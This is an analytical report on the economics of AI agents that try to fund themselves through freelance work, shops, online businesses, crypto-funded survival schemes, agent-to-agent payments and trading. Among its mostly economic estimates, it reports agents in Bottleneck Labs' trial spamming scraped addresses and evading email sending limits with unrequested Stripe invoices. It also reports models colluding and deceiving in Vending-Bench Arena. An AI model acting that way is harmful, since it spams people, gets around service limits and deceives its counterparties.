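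ClawWork in effect sets the income formula's hire rate to 100 percent and its commission, bid charge and bidding time to zero. It also replaces the success rate with the quality score, so an agent receives partial pay for work that a client might reject.

Using a model as the grader adds another uncertainty. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human decisions on earlier models. On newer models, the judge was far too lenient, passing 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.33 percent. One of GPT-5.5's projects included a convincing picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the accompanying 3D model was crude, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

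ClawWork uses a different grader and different tasks, so these error rates do not apply to it. Even if its grader had inflated earnings tenfold, the leading agent would still have earned about $2,000 at a cost of less than $9. The guaranteed supply of paid work affects the result much more than grading errors would.

At $160 a job, an agent would need to complete more than nine paid jobs an hour, or about 225 a day, to earn $1,500 an hour. The experienced freelancers in the Remote Labor Index had averaged 89 jobs and $23,364 in earnings over their entire time on Upwork. The leading agent in ClawWork received 85 percent of that sum in less than nine hours.

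The market could not support many agents at that rate. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of freelance platforms, cites the data firm Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025, or about 6,000 a day. At 225 jobs a day each, 27 agents would need all of them, including the jobs that no agent can do.

ClawWork's cost figures are more useful than its income figures. The leading agent spent about 7 cents per task, so inference would be a trivial part of the cost of a real job. If the agent did a $259 job for 7 cents, clients accepted only one result in ten, and the platform charged the same commission and bid fee as before, each job won would bring in an average of about $23 after commission, enough to pay for 11 bids. The agent would spend nearly all its money on bids.

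### Finding someone to pay

One could conclude from the test results that agents should soon earn large margins, since the best of them produce acceptable work for a fraction of a professional's price. The Center for AI Safety has suggested that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. But agents that do good work may still have no buyers. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial had to find their own customers, and they had no revenue in 72 hours. That trial was short and did not focus on freelance work, but it did require agents to find customers, which the benchmarks do not.

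Recent figures from Upwork support the second view, at least for small jobs. Huxiu reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index, at $200, is within that range. Vollna found that postings in 2025 fell in 11 of 12 main categories, by 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. Huxiu attributes the decline to clients now doing much of this work themselves with ChatGPT and similar tools. If so, the jobs that agents do best are among the first to disappear from the market, because clients have access to the same models.

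Demand has grown in other areas. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in a year, but average pay per contract fell by 13 percent. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours than other projects. AI projects may therefore pay less than they did a year earlier but still more than other projects. Huxiu reports that clients want expert experience for nearly half of the AI-related IT projects on Upwork, which puts much of this work out of reach for a newcomer.

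A new agent has no reviews or work history, so it would depend on clients willing to hire beginners. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the market as a whole. The 5 percent hire rate in the worked example may therefore be too optimistic for an agent's first months. If a site bars automated sellers, the agent's hire rate there is zero unless it breaks the rules, in which case it risks losing its account and any money it has not yet withdrawn.

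Clients also have to spend time checking the work. In GDPval, experts needed more than an hour on average to compare two results for one task. A client who hired agents with a 41.3 percent success rate would have to examine an average of 2.4 results to find a usable one. Agents could charge less to compensate, but they would then need a higher hire rate to break even. Competition between agents would push prices down further.

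The success rate also affects the hire rate, because clients leave reviews. An agent with Fable 5.2's score would disappoint nearly six clients in ten and would soon have a poor record. A reliable agent would gain repeat customers, who cost nothing to find. If half of all satisfied clients returned with another job, each winning bid would lead to an average of 1.26 jobs for an agent with a 41.3 percent success rate and two jobs for an agent that never failed. On the $200 report, the hire rate needed to break even would fall from 4.6 to 3.7 percent for the first agent and from 1.6 to 0.8 percent for the second.

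## Income from running a shop or an online business

An agent with its own business does not have to win each job from a client. It does have to attract customers, and it pays for stock, premises and advertising whether or not anyone buys. It breaks even when

visitors per day × share who buy × margin per sale ≥ operating cost per day

Margin is the sale price minus the cost of the goods and any payment fees. For a shop, operating cost includes rent and wages as well as inference.

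The real-money trials so far differ mainly in where the visitors came from. Anthropic's office shop had customers from the start, Andon Labs rented space on a busy street to attract them, and Bottleneck Labs left its agents to find them online.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office. Andon Labs built the hardware and software and kept the shelves stocked. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, set prices and dealt with customers. Claudius lost money. It tended to quote a low price without checking what the item would cost the shop, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

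For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent, Claudius, better tools. Claudius could now look up customer records and what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. Few weeks now ended in a loss, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also added a supervising agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite Cash's supervision, and gives more credit to a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

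Anthropic reports profits over time and margins by product, but does not say whether it deducted inference or staff time. One of Cash's messages set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, or about $163 a day, and counted $2,649.20 so far. Cash also set a minimum margin of 50 percent. A shop that met both targets would have had about $82 a day, or $3.40 an hour, to cover its models and everything else except the goods. An agent running around the clock at $5 an hour would cost $120 a day. A model bill under $82 a day is plausible for an agent that runs only when a customer writes to it, but this shop had three agents, and two of them sometimes exchanged messages with each other through the night.

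People also delivered the goods and filled the shelves, and they checked every purchase because Claudius could not pay by itself. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to sell engraved tungsten at a profit. The shop had free space and a building full of potential customers.

Anthropic's staff were also fairly forgiving customers once they tired of tricking the agent. Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the set-up in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, which bankrupted the business. A few customers like that could cancel out the profit from many honest ones.

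### A shop with rent and wages

Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget, a company card and instructions to make a profit at Andon Market, its shop in San Francisco. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, found painters and interviewed the staff. According to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), the rent is $7,500 a month and two clerks earn $22 to $24 an hour.

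A boutique run by an AI agent called Luna had lost about $13,000 when NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reported on it in its first month. Luna predicted that the shop would be profitable within three months. The founders told KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely, though they thought later models might manage it.

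etailment reported that after about five months the shop had sales of roughly $20,000, a model bill of about the same size and a little over $60,000 left in its budget. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot saw the shop's sales on its monitors in September and described revenue as far below the cost of tokens, so model costs may have been higher than sales.

The loss seems to be larger than the fall in the budget. If the shop's revenue went into the same account, Luna spent about $60,000 in five months. The ledger below uses the reported rent, sales and model bill. It assumes that one clerk is on duty for 50 hours a week at $23 an hour and that goods cost half their sale price. It leaves out the cost of fitting out the shop.

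| Line | Five months |
|---|---|
| Sales | +$20,000 |
| Goods sold (assumed) | −$10,000 |
| Rent | −$37,500 |
| Clerks (assumed) | −$25,000 |
| Model | −$20,000 |
| **Result** | **−$72,500** |

These costs come to $92,500, which is $32,500 more than Luna appears to have spent. Andon Labs employs the clerks and owes Anthropic for the model, so it probably paid some of these bills directly. If losses continued at the rate in the ledger, $100,000 would last about seven months. The three-year lease commits whoever signed it to $270,000 in rent, nearly three times Luna's whole budget.

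The shop would still have lost $52,500 if inference had been free. To cover every cost in the ledger, it would have needed sales of about $1,100 a day, but it took in only about $133. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. If that figure refers to sales, half would pay for goods and the other $250 would cover only the rent.

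Luna's mistakes caused some of the shortfall in sales. It ordered candles in every size and scent, and listed 1,000 toilet seat covers, bought for the staff bathroom, as merchandise. It asked $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. The goods had no price labels, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask. A scheduling error closed the shop for three days. But the shop also had few visitors. SFGate's reporter found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. During an hour that *IEEE Spectrum* described, two people came in and left with free pins and stickers.

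The founders helped with more than money. They signed the lease, and they dealt with permits when Luna struggled, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). They also stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law. Stan's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that they had to prompt Luna to fire a worker for the first time. The clerk had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy until Andon Labs asked it to look for the rules. The remaining clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself.

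Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona does the ordering. In its first week of stocking up, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026). Early coverage was nonetheless enthusiastic, including PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which describes the café after two weeks. By late November, neither the café nor the San Francisco shop had made a profit, which 유 attributes to high rent and wages (*AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집*, 2026).

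Reports on the company's vending machines conflict. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French account of the company's new business platform, describes the office vending machine as profitable by late 2025. iXBT's *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that the projects on the platform, which include vending machines, radio stations, the shop and the café, still lose money. Both accounts could be right if the machines earn a margin on their goods, but not enough to cover the cost of running the model and paying the people who fill them. Or iXBT may have applied a statement about the shop and café to everything on the platform.

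### Online businesses with no customers

An online business avoids rent and most wages, and Andon Labs itself considers software businesses more likely to succeed than shops. But an online business has no passing foot traffic to bring in customers. In Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour trial, the agent's finished iPhone app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. At $4.99 a year, the agent's first discount price, about 90 new subscribers would have covered the $447 loss, before the app store's commission.

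The agent found several things to improve in the app and made sound changes to the code, but it struggled to reach customers. It then spent most of the day looking for a way to do so. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. It sent a burst of emails to people who had signed up to test the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, and shortly before the deadline it made the app free.

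The agent had trouble even spending money. The bank's card service had a fault, so the agent never received the security code for its virtual card. When its login for a second card expired, it logged back in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer but had no login for the account. Bottleneck Labs accepts that it had not tested the card service adequately, so some of these failures were due to the trial's set-up and not the model's ability.

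For the second trial, Bottleneck Labs gave its seven agents $300, 72 hours and better equipment, including a Stripe payment account each and a browser service meant to get past bot checks. The agents had no existing product. Bottleneck Labs counted 2,797 emails, 76 views of paid advertisements, 11 genuine visitors and no users. The only payment was $5 that one agent paid itself.

An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public software projects. It sent the owners free reports, hoping to sell them longer ones. When its email service stopped it from sending more, it subscribed to another, which blocked it after 113 messages. It got around these limits by sending 50 invoices for unrequested work through Stripe, which emails every invoice to the recipient. An agent running on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the forum Hacker News and advertised a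 CV-rewriting service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. This agent also turned to Stripe invoices when it reached its email limit.

The agents sent spam to find customers but soon ran into sending limits, and Bottleneck Labs halted the Qwen agent because of complaints. No sales came from 2,797 emails, though the true rate could still have been as high as about one sale per 930 emails (at 95 percent confidence, treating each email as an independent attempt). At $49 a sale, the lowest price on Qwen's invoices, each email would then earn about 5 cents at most. The seven agents spent $1.14 for every email they sent, though some of that money paid for other work.

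Almost all the agents slept through most of the trial. This is sensible for an agent that is waiting for replies and has to pay for its own inference, but less useful when nobody has heard of the business.

### What a visitor is worth

Suppose an agent sells a $49 report to one in 50 visitors and pays a card fee of 30 cents plus 2.9 percent on each sale. The one-in-50 rate is an assumption because the trials produced no sales. Each sale brings in $47.28 after the fee, or about 95 cents per visitor. An agent that costs $120 a day needs 127 visitors a day to break even, and one that costs $24 a day needs 26. Advertising makes sense only if it costs less than 95 cents per visitor.

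The seven agents spent $3,193 and got 11 visitors, or $290 per visitor. If one visitor in 50 would buy a product, 11 visitors would give only a 20 percent chance of making any sale. The trial therefore shows that the agents did badly at attracting visitors, but it provides little evidence about whether their products were worth buying.

The sponsor had already solved several problems an independent agent would face, including bank accounts, card payments and proof of identity. The browser service should also have reduced the trouble with bot checks, but traffic remained negligible. Better access may not be enough for an agent with no audience or reputation.

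Agents do better when someone else supplies the buyers. *Andon Labs lance Pion* describes an internal classified-ads market that Anthropic ran in April 2026, in which Claude negotiated real-money deals for 69 employees. The agents completed 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total, or about $21.50 each. A 10 percent commission would have come to about $400. Closing a sale does not seem to be the main difficulty for current agents, at least when both sides have already agreed to take part.

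Part of a shop's rent pays for access to the people who walk past. If an online agent has to spend as much on advertising as a shop spends on rent, going online saves less than it appears to.

### The simulated vending machine

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a language model runs a vending machine business for a year in simulation. Anthropic says Andon Labs built it to test whether models can work for days or weeks without human intervention. When it launched in late 2024, every model failed. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, wrote to the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, Claude Opus 4 beat the human baseline in May 2025, and each new model since then has scored higher.

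A month after Opus 4 passed that mark, Anthropic reported that its real shop was losing money. The shop ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which probably explains some of the gap between the simulated and real results. Andon Labs nonetheless concluded that simulation was not enough. Its early agents in the physical shop gave goods away, turned down good deals and made up objects.

The simulation leaves out several costs and obstacles that arose in the real trials. The software supplies the customers, so the agent needs to stock and price its goods well but never has to make anyone aware of the business. Simulated customers don't spend weeks trying to get a free tungsten cube, no clerk arrives late, and no email provider blocks the seller's account. A high score shows that a model can keep a simple business in order for a long time. An agent needs that ability to run a real shop, but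 it could have it and still fail to attract customers.

Some simulated profits may also depend on behaviour that real customers and payment companies would punish. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents compete, Andon Labs observed collusion and deception by Claude Opus 4.6 and later models. Anthropic took this into account when it trained Opus 4.8, which deceived less. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. Bottleneck Labs' agents were also ruthless, but this resulted only in complaints and voided invoices.

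### Short trials by interested firms

A person who started a business with $300 would probably not have a customer after three days either. Online businesses build up search rankings, reviews and repeat customers over months, so a 72-hour trial is too short to measure their effect. But more time would help only if traffic grew. At the trial's rate, the seven agents would attract about 1,340 visitors in a year. If one in 50 bought a $49 report, the agents would earn about $1,300, while inference would cost roughly $345,000. Andon Market was still making a loss after more than seven months.

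There were also few trials. None of the eight online agents made a sale, but the true success rate could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence, if their attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. Someone who launched many agents might need only a few to succeed. The seven agents cost $456 each, so if one in 20 succeeded, it would have to earn more than $9,100 to cover the cost of all 20.

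None of the firms gave a person the same budget and task, so the losses do not show how much worse Luna was than a person. A human manager might also have lost money on a $7,500 lease in that location, and the founders had said from the start that they did not expect the shop to be lucrative. The missing comparison does not affect the break-even condition, because an agent has to cover its costs whether or not a person could.

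A more awkward problem is that firms may run these shops for publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to market the start-up. Petersson spoke at a conference for executives in June, where Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, presented the work as a striking demonstration of autonomous AI. A firm that wants attention may choose an expensive street or publish the funniest mistakes, and a spectacular failure can attract as much attention as a success.

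Publicity is unlikely to have made the sales figures too low. Newspapers and television stations gave Andon Market advertising that an ordinary new shop could not afford, yet it took in only about $133 a day. Andon Labs also has a commercial reason to report success, which makes its admission that the shop and café lose money more credible. It now offers its platform, Pion, to other businesses and plans to take fees linked to their revenue.

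Pion could provide better evidence, because owners can use it to hand over businesses that already have customers. Comparing the accounts from before and after the handover would show whether an agent can keep an existing business profitable. Andon Labs is offering free tokens to the most promising projects, so readers will need to add the cost of those tokens to the projects' expenses.

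## Trials of agents that stop when their money runs out

In the business trials, the sponsor paid the model bill whether or not the agent sold anything. Some developers have removed that guarantee. They give each agent its own balance and let it stop when the balance reaches zero. An observer can then work out how much money the agent has taken in:

money received = final balance − opening balance + cost per hour × hours run

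An agent that started with $50, costs $1 an hour to run and still has $10 after 30 days must have received $680. That money could have come from customers, from speculators or from a creator who topped up the wallet, so survival alone does not prove that an agent earns enough to cover its costs.

Two research designs stop an agent when its money runs out, but neither tests whether the agent can earn. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a blockchain program sets a charge, deducts it from the agent's account in every cycle, and rejects the cycle if the account falls below a set floor. The test runs lasted 24 and 168 cycles. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that rents more servers and copies itself onto them. Its tests used replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so any profit was simulated.

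### Conway's Automaton

The best-known system of this kind is Automaton, open-source software that Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced on 18 February 2026. According to the project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, a new agent creates a crypto wallet, uses it to sign up for Conway's servers and models, and begins work on its creator's instructions. On each turn it reads its balance and history, decides what to do, calls a tool and reads the result. It pays in stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. A successful agent can fund a copy of itself that has its own wallet.

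Four "survival tiers" reduce spending as the balance falls. The balances and hourly costs in this table are assumptions.

| Tier | What the agent does | Balance | Cost per hour | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a frontier model | $100 to $20 | $5.00 | 16 |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks | $20 to $5 | $1.00 | 15 |
| Critical | Uses a model as little as possible while looking for income | $5 to $0 | $0.25 | 20 |
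| Dead | Stops | $0 | – | – |

This agent lasts 51 hours without income. If it had stayed in the normal tier throughout, it would have lasted 20.

The extra time is worth less than it appears, because the agent runs on a weaker model during it. Suppose an attempt at a four-hour job costs $20 on the $5 model and succeeds 40 percent of the time, so each accepted job costs $50. On the $1 model an attempt costs $4, but if it succeeds 5 percent of the time, each accepted job costs $80. Switching lowers the cost per accepted job only if the cheaper model succeeds more than 8 percent of the time. Like pausing, the tiers help most when the agent is already owed money.

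Conway Research calls Automaton "the first AI that can earn its own existence", but its documentation gives no revenue figures. According to the documentation, honest work is the only path to survival, yet the software also has a command that lets the creator add funds. An Automaton could therefore still be running after a month because it found customers or because its creator added money.

Wen's account in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) is better evidence of spending than of earning. He said that thousands of agents were running, that they used up server credits within minutes each time he loaded another $1,000, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He may have been subsidizing the agents by giving the credits away. Even if the agents bought them, the money may have come from their creators. If 18,000 creators each put $5 into a wallet, they would generate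 $90,000 of demand for computing before any agent had made a sale. Wen was vague about which agents made money and expected most to fail.

Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, reports that more than 18,000 Automatons registered within days. Registration is a poor guide to how many were working. Automatons register on a blockchain called Base, under a standard for agent identities. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all registrations under that standard on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 15 percent of those on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service, compared with 3 and 4 percent on the other two. If Automatons were typical of Base, about 2,700 of the 18,000 would have had such a file. Some of the others could still have been running, since an agent that only trades doesn't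 need to list a service.

Supporters of the project also created a CONWAY coin, which according to Nancy briefly reached a market value above $11 million and then fell sharply. The coin's promoters claimed that part of its trading fees went to Wen. Any such fees would be the sponsor's income from publicity about the agents and would not measure the agents' own sales.

Outside opinion was divided. ForkLog quotes Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who replied to Wen that such agents were "generating slop instead of solving useful problems". Denis Romanovskiy of the software company Softswiss accepted that agents could already earn some revenue but thought them too unreliable to work unsupervised. Chris Sorensen, who runs the company Armor, argued that revenue was not the problem, because AI can already spot price differences between markets and improve advertising. But an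 agent can earn revenue in these ways and still cost more to run than it earns. None of the three supported his view with an agent's accounts.

### Spore.fun and its one survivor

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computing for crypto, launched an earlier experiment, Spore.fun, in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) followed its agents for four months and interviewed the developers for their case study, *Spore in the Wild*.

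Each Spore agent issues a meme coin and promotes it on the social network X. It rents computing from Phala and pays for it with the money the coin brings in. If the coin's total valuation reaches $500,000, the agent creates one or more offspring with small random changes to its settings. If the valuation stays below that for a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down.

The shutdown rule therefore favors agents with popular coins. An agent with enough money in its wallet for months of computing would still have to stop if its coin failed to catch on. A coin's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and the agent could never collect that amount. On 18 May 2025, the original agent's coin had a market value of $1.1 million, while its wallet held $114,072.

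The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, but by May 2025 only the original was still running. At a running cost of $5 an hour, the opening balance in its wallet would have paid for two years and seven months of operation, but this does not show that the agent covered its costs in an ordinary week.

Hu and Rong conclude that self-funding worked as the developers had designed it, and an agent could indeed turn coin sales into computing. But the buyers were speculators, and one developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that people bought the first two offspring's coins almost immediately. To attract attention, the agent posted 17,232 times between January and April, and nearly all of the posts were replies. All the agents depended on demand for meme coins, so a slump could shut down many of them at once. The 13 descendants therefore provide much less evidence than 13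 independent businesses would.

The agents also needed their developers to step in. Trading bots called snipers bought up new coins the moment they appeared, which wiped out the first generation of launches. The developers then spread each launch over seven candidate coins. After ordinary buyers complained, the developers wrote a longer launch procedure that abandoned any coin with suspicious early trading. Hu and Rong describe these repairs as crucial to the survival of later generations. If this work took 40 hours at $100 an hour, it would add $4,000 to the agents' costs.

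### Payments made out of curiosity

Unlike speculators, who hope to get their money back, some people pay an agent because they find it interesting or feel sorry for it. iLands, a 2026 project covered by Nature, has about 80,000 agents with finite token balances. Some emailed researchers to ask for paid work. One received $20 and then $50 after a philosopher publicised its email.

At $1 an hour, $70 would keep an agent running for almost three days. One could estimate how much of the money was payment for the work by finding out what a buyer would pay for the same work without knowing that an agent had done it. If that price were $10, the other $60, or 86 percent, would be novelty income. Repeat orders are another test, because someone who pays out of curiosity has little reason to do so twice. Two payments to one agent are too few for either test.

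Novelty income is also hard to share among many agents. Suppose each new agent that makes the same appeal receives half as much as the one before. If the first gets $70, all of them together would get less than $140, however many there were. If all 80,000 agents sent one email a week, they would send more than 11,000 a day, and researchers would soon filter them out. Bottleneck Labs' agents had already sent 2,797 emails offering ordinary services without making a sale.

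The largest such payment went to Truth Terminal, an AI account on X that began as performance art. According to Hu and Rong, it received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. That would cover more than a year of running costs at $5 an hour, but an estimate of what a typical agent earns should leave it out. Income from entertaining a paying audience month after month should count, because that agent has a product people want. Novelty payments can also fund an agent while it looks for regular customers.

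### How much software pays other software

Agents might not need human customers if they could sell to one another. In x402, the main payment system for this, a program requests data or a service, and the seller's server replies with a price. The program signs a payment in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.

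Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. Because every payment is public, the researchers could trace money into and out of each wallet. They used these links to group wallets that appeared to belong together, then sorted the payments into three types.

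| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| To the same wallet, or inside a fully closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Inside a group of linked wallets | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a recipient with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Payments from a wallet to itself are certainly artificial. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in about two weeks. Payments within a group of wallets that share a funder are less clear. In the largest group, the funder sent money to 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, and 98 percent of that recipient's money went back to the funder. But a company that holds wallets for its customers also funds many of them from one account, so some payments within a group may be real purchases. Even if every group with weaker evidence were legitimate, 72 percent of all payments would still be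 artificial or internal.

An operator has good reason to pay itself, because public rankings order services by number of payments and the prices of some crypto tokens depend partly on the same number. Facilitators pay the network fees, so an extra payment costs the operator almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator introduced a charge per payment, and daily payments fell by about 684,000. The charge may not explain the whole drop, because some large groups were winding down in the same weeks.

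Independent trade over the 280 days was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all trade that could not be proved artificial. The lower figure includes only payments between parties with no known link, made to services listed in the main public catalogue, which is run by the crypto company Coinbase. It excludes private services, so it may be much too low. The table compares these limits with two other measurements, all in dollars a day.

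| Measurement | Period | Dollars a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, all payments | 280 days to June 2026 | 157,600 |
| Ling and colleagues, upper limit for independent trade | 280 days to June 2026 | 72,400 |
| Ling and colleagues, lower limit for independent trade | 280 days to June 2026 | 671 |
| Jin and colleagues, all payments | 30 days to August 2026 | 21,300 |
| AgentMarketIndex, calls at list price | 30 days to December 2026 | 2,500 |

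At $1 an hour, the lower limit would pay for 28 agents and the upper limit for about 3,000.

The fourth row comes from *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found 11.6 million payments worth $639,049 in 30 days. The paper describes this as an active market of frequent, small payments between 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. Jin and colleagues confirmed that each payment took place, but not that the buyer and seller were independent. The average seller received $7.58 in the month. If only 29 percent of the value went to unlinked recipients, as in the earlier period, the average would be $2.20. The number of sellers may also be misleading, because Jin and colleagues counted five recipients for every payer, while Ling and colleagues counted about four payers for every recipient.

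AgentMarketIndex's total, which averages 78 cents per service, is a list-price figure from a site with an interest in the market it measures.

Averages are misleading here because few sellers earn much. In June 2026, the Coinbase catalogue had 25,163 listings on Base for only 811 recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime income was $3.96, enough to run an agent for about four hours at $1 an hour. Only 97 had earned $100 or more. A simple data service doesn't need its own model, but even a server at 50 cents a day would have cost $140 over the 280 days. Most of the highest earners in the catalogue belonged to linked groups.

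New sellers have little chance to stand out through good reviews. Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6 percent of reviewers on Base as apparently coordinated accounts, and estimated that faking or destroying a reputation there costs a median of less than a third of a cent. Some sellers also fail to collect what they are owed. Jin and colleagues found bug reports about x402 software that did the work without completing the payment.

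x402 sales are not necessarily income for agents. Many of the sellers may be ordinary companies that offer data or computing, and an agent's payment to them is a cost to the agent. The buyers may not all be independent agents. Wallets that paid for listed services were usually much more active at some hours than at others, which Ling and colleagues associate with human demand. Wallets in the artificial group paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock.

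### Successes and failures that nobody sees

Someone who looks for examples of self-funding agents will mostly find the ones that attracted attention. An agent with a popular coin posts about it, while an agent with an empty wallet cannot send another email. The bias can be large:

apparent success rate = s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Here s is the true share of agents that succeed, a is the chance that a success becomes publicly known, and b is the chance that a failure does. Suppose 1 percent of agents succeed, and half of the successes but only 1 percent of the failures become known. Out of 10,000 agents, the public would hear of 50 successes and 99 failures, and the success rate would appear to be 34 percent.

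Wen describes a bias in the other direction, saying that agents with a profitable trading method keep quiet about it, as human traders do. If only one success in 1,000 became known and the other figures stayed the same, the apparent rate would be 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true one. His argument is reasonable for trading but doesn't apply to an agent that needs to advertise for customers. It also isn't evidence of profit, because an agent that hides its earnings looks the same from outside as one that has none.

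Spore.fun avoids part of this problem because its family tree includes the agents that stopped. The same could be done for Automaton, since a wallet's payments remain public after its agent stops. A researcher could take every agent that registered in a given week, exclude deposits from each agent's creator and from linked wallets, and compare the remaining income with the agent's operating costs after 90 days. A fairly small sample could rule out a high success rate. If none of 300 randomly chosen agents had covered its costs, the researcher could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the agents had.

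## Estimating profit from financial and crypto trading

A trading agent does not need to find a customer. Markets quote a price to anyone with an account, results arrive within hours or days, and crypto exchanges that run on a blockchain usually require only a wallet. But a trader's income depends on how much money it already has. A trading agent breaks even when

excess return × capital ≥ operating cost

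Excess return is what the agent earns after trading fees, minus what the same money would earn in a passive investment such as an index fund. If passive returns counted, any agent with enough capital would be self-funding, whether or not it could trade.

An agent that costs $5 an hour costs $43,800 a year to run continuously. To cover that cost with an excess return of 5 percent a year, it needs $876,000 of capital. At $1 an hour, it needs about $175,000. Most actively managed funds lag behind the market, so 5 percent is an ambitious target.

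The table gives the yearly excess return that an agent needs at three levels of operating cost.

| Capital | $5 an hour | $1 an hour | 20 cents a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 438% | 88% | 0.7% |
| $100,000 | 44% | 9% | 0.07% |
| $1,000,000 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.007% |

The last column is for an agent that makes one 20,000-token call to Claude Fable 5.2 each day. A small account can cover that cost if one short call a day is enough to find profitable trades.

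Frequent trading can reduce the capital needed, because the agent uses the same money repeatedly. If it gained 0.1 percent of its capital every day before trading costs, it would earn 36.5 percent a year without compounding, and $120,000 would be enough to support the $5-an-hour agent. However, each trade incurs a fee plus the gap between the buying and selling prices, and if these costs also came to 0.1 percent of capital a day, they would cancel the entire gain.

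A trading agent can also lose the capital its future income depends on, whereas an agent whose freelance work is rejected loses only what it spent on the attempt. Even without bad trades, a $10,000 account with no excess return would cover only 83 days of continuous operation at $5 an hour.

### Why public information is worth little

When a company reports good results, traders buy its shares until the price reflects the news. An agent that reads the report afterwards and buys shares pays a price that already includes the news. To profit, it has to know something the price does not reflect, or interpret the news better than the traders who set the price.

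The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all available information. If they did, nobody could recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would stop reflecting what research could discover. Some mispricing must therefore remain to pay for the research. In their model, traders keep buying information until those who have it do no better, after paying for it, than those who don't.

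Even a diligent agent is poorly positioned to collect the reward if it has little capital, because analysing a company costs about the same whether the investor has $10,000 or $1 billion. To recover $43,800 in research costs, the larger investor needs an excess return of 0.0044 percent, while the smaller one needs 438 percent. A large fund can therefore profit from mispricings far too small to cover the agent's costs, and the fund's trades remove those mispricings.

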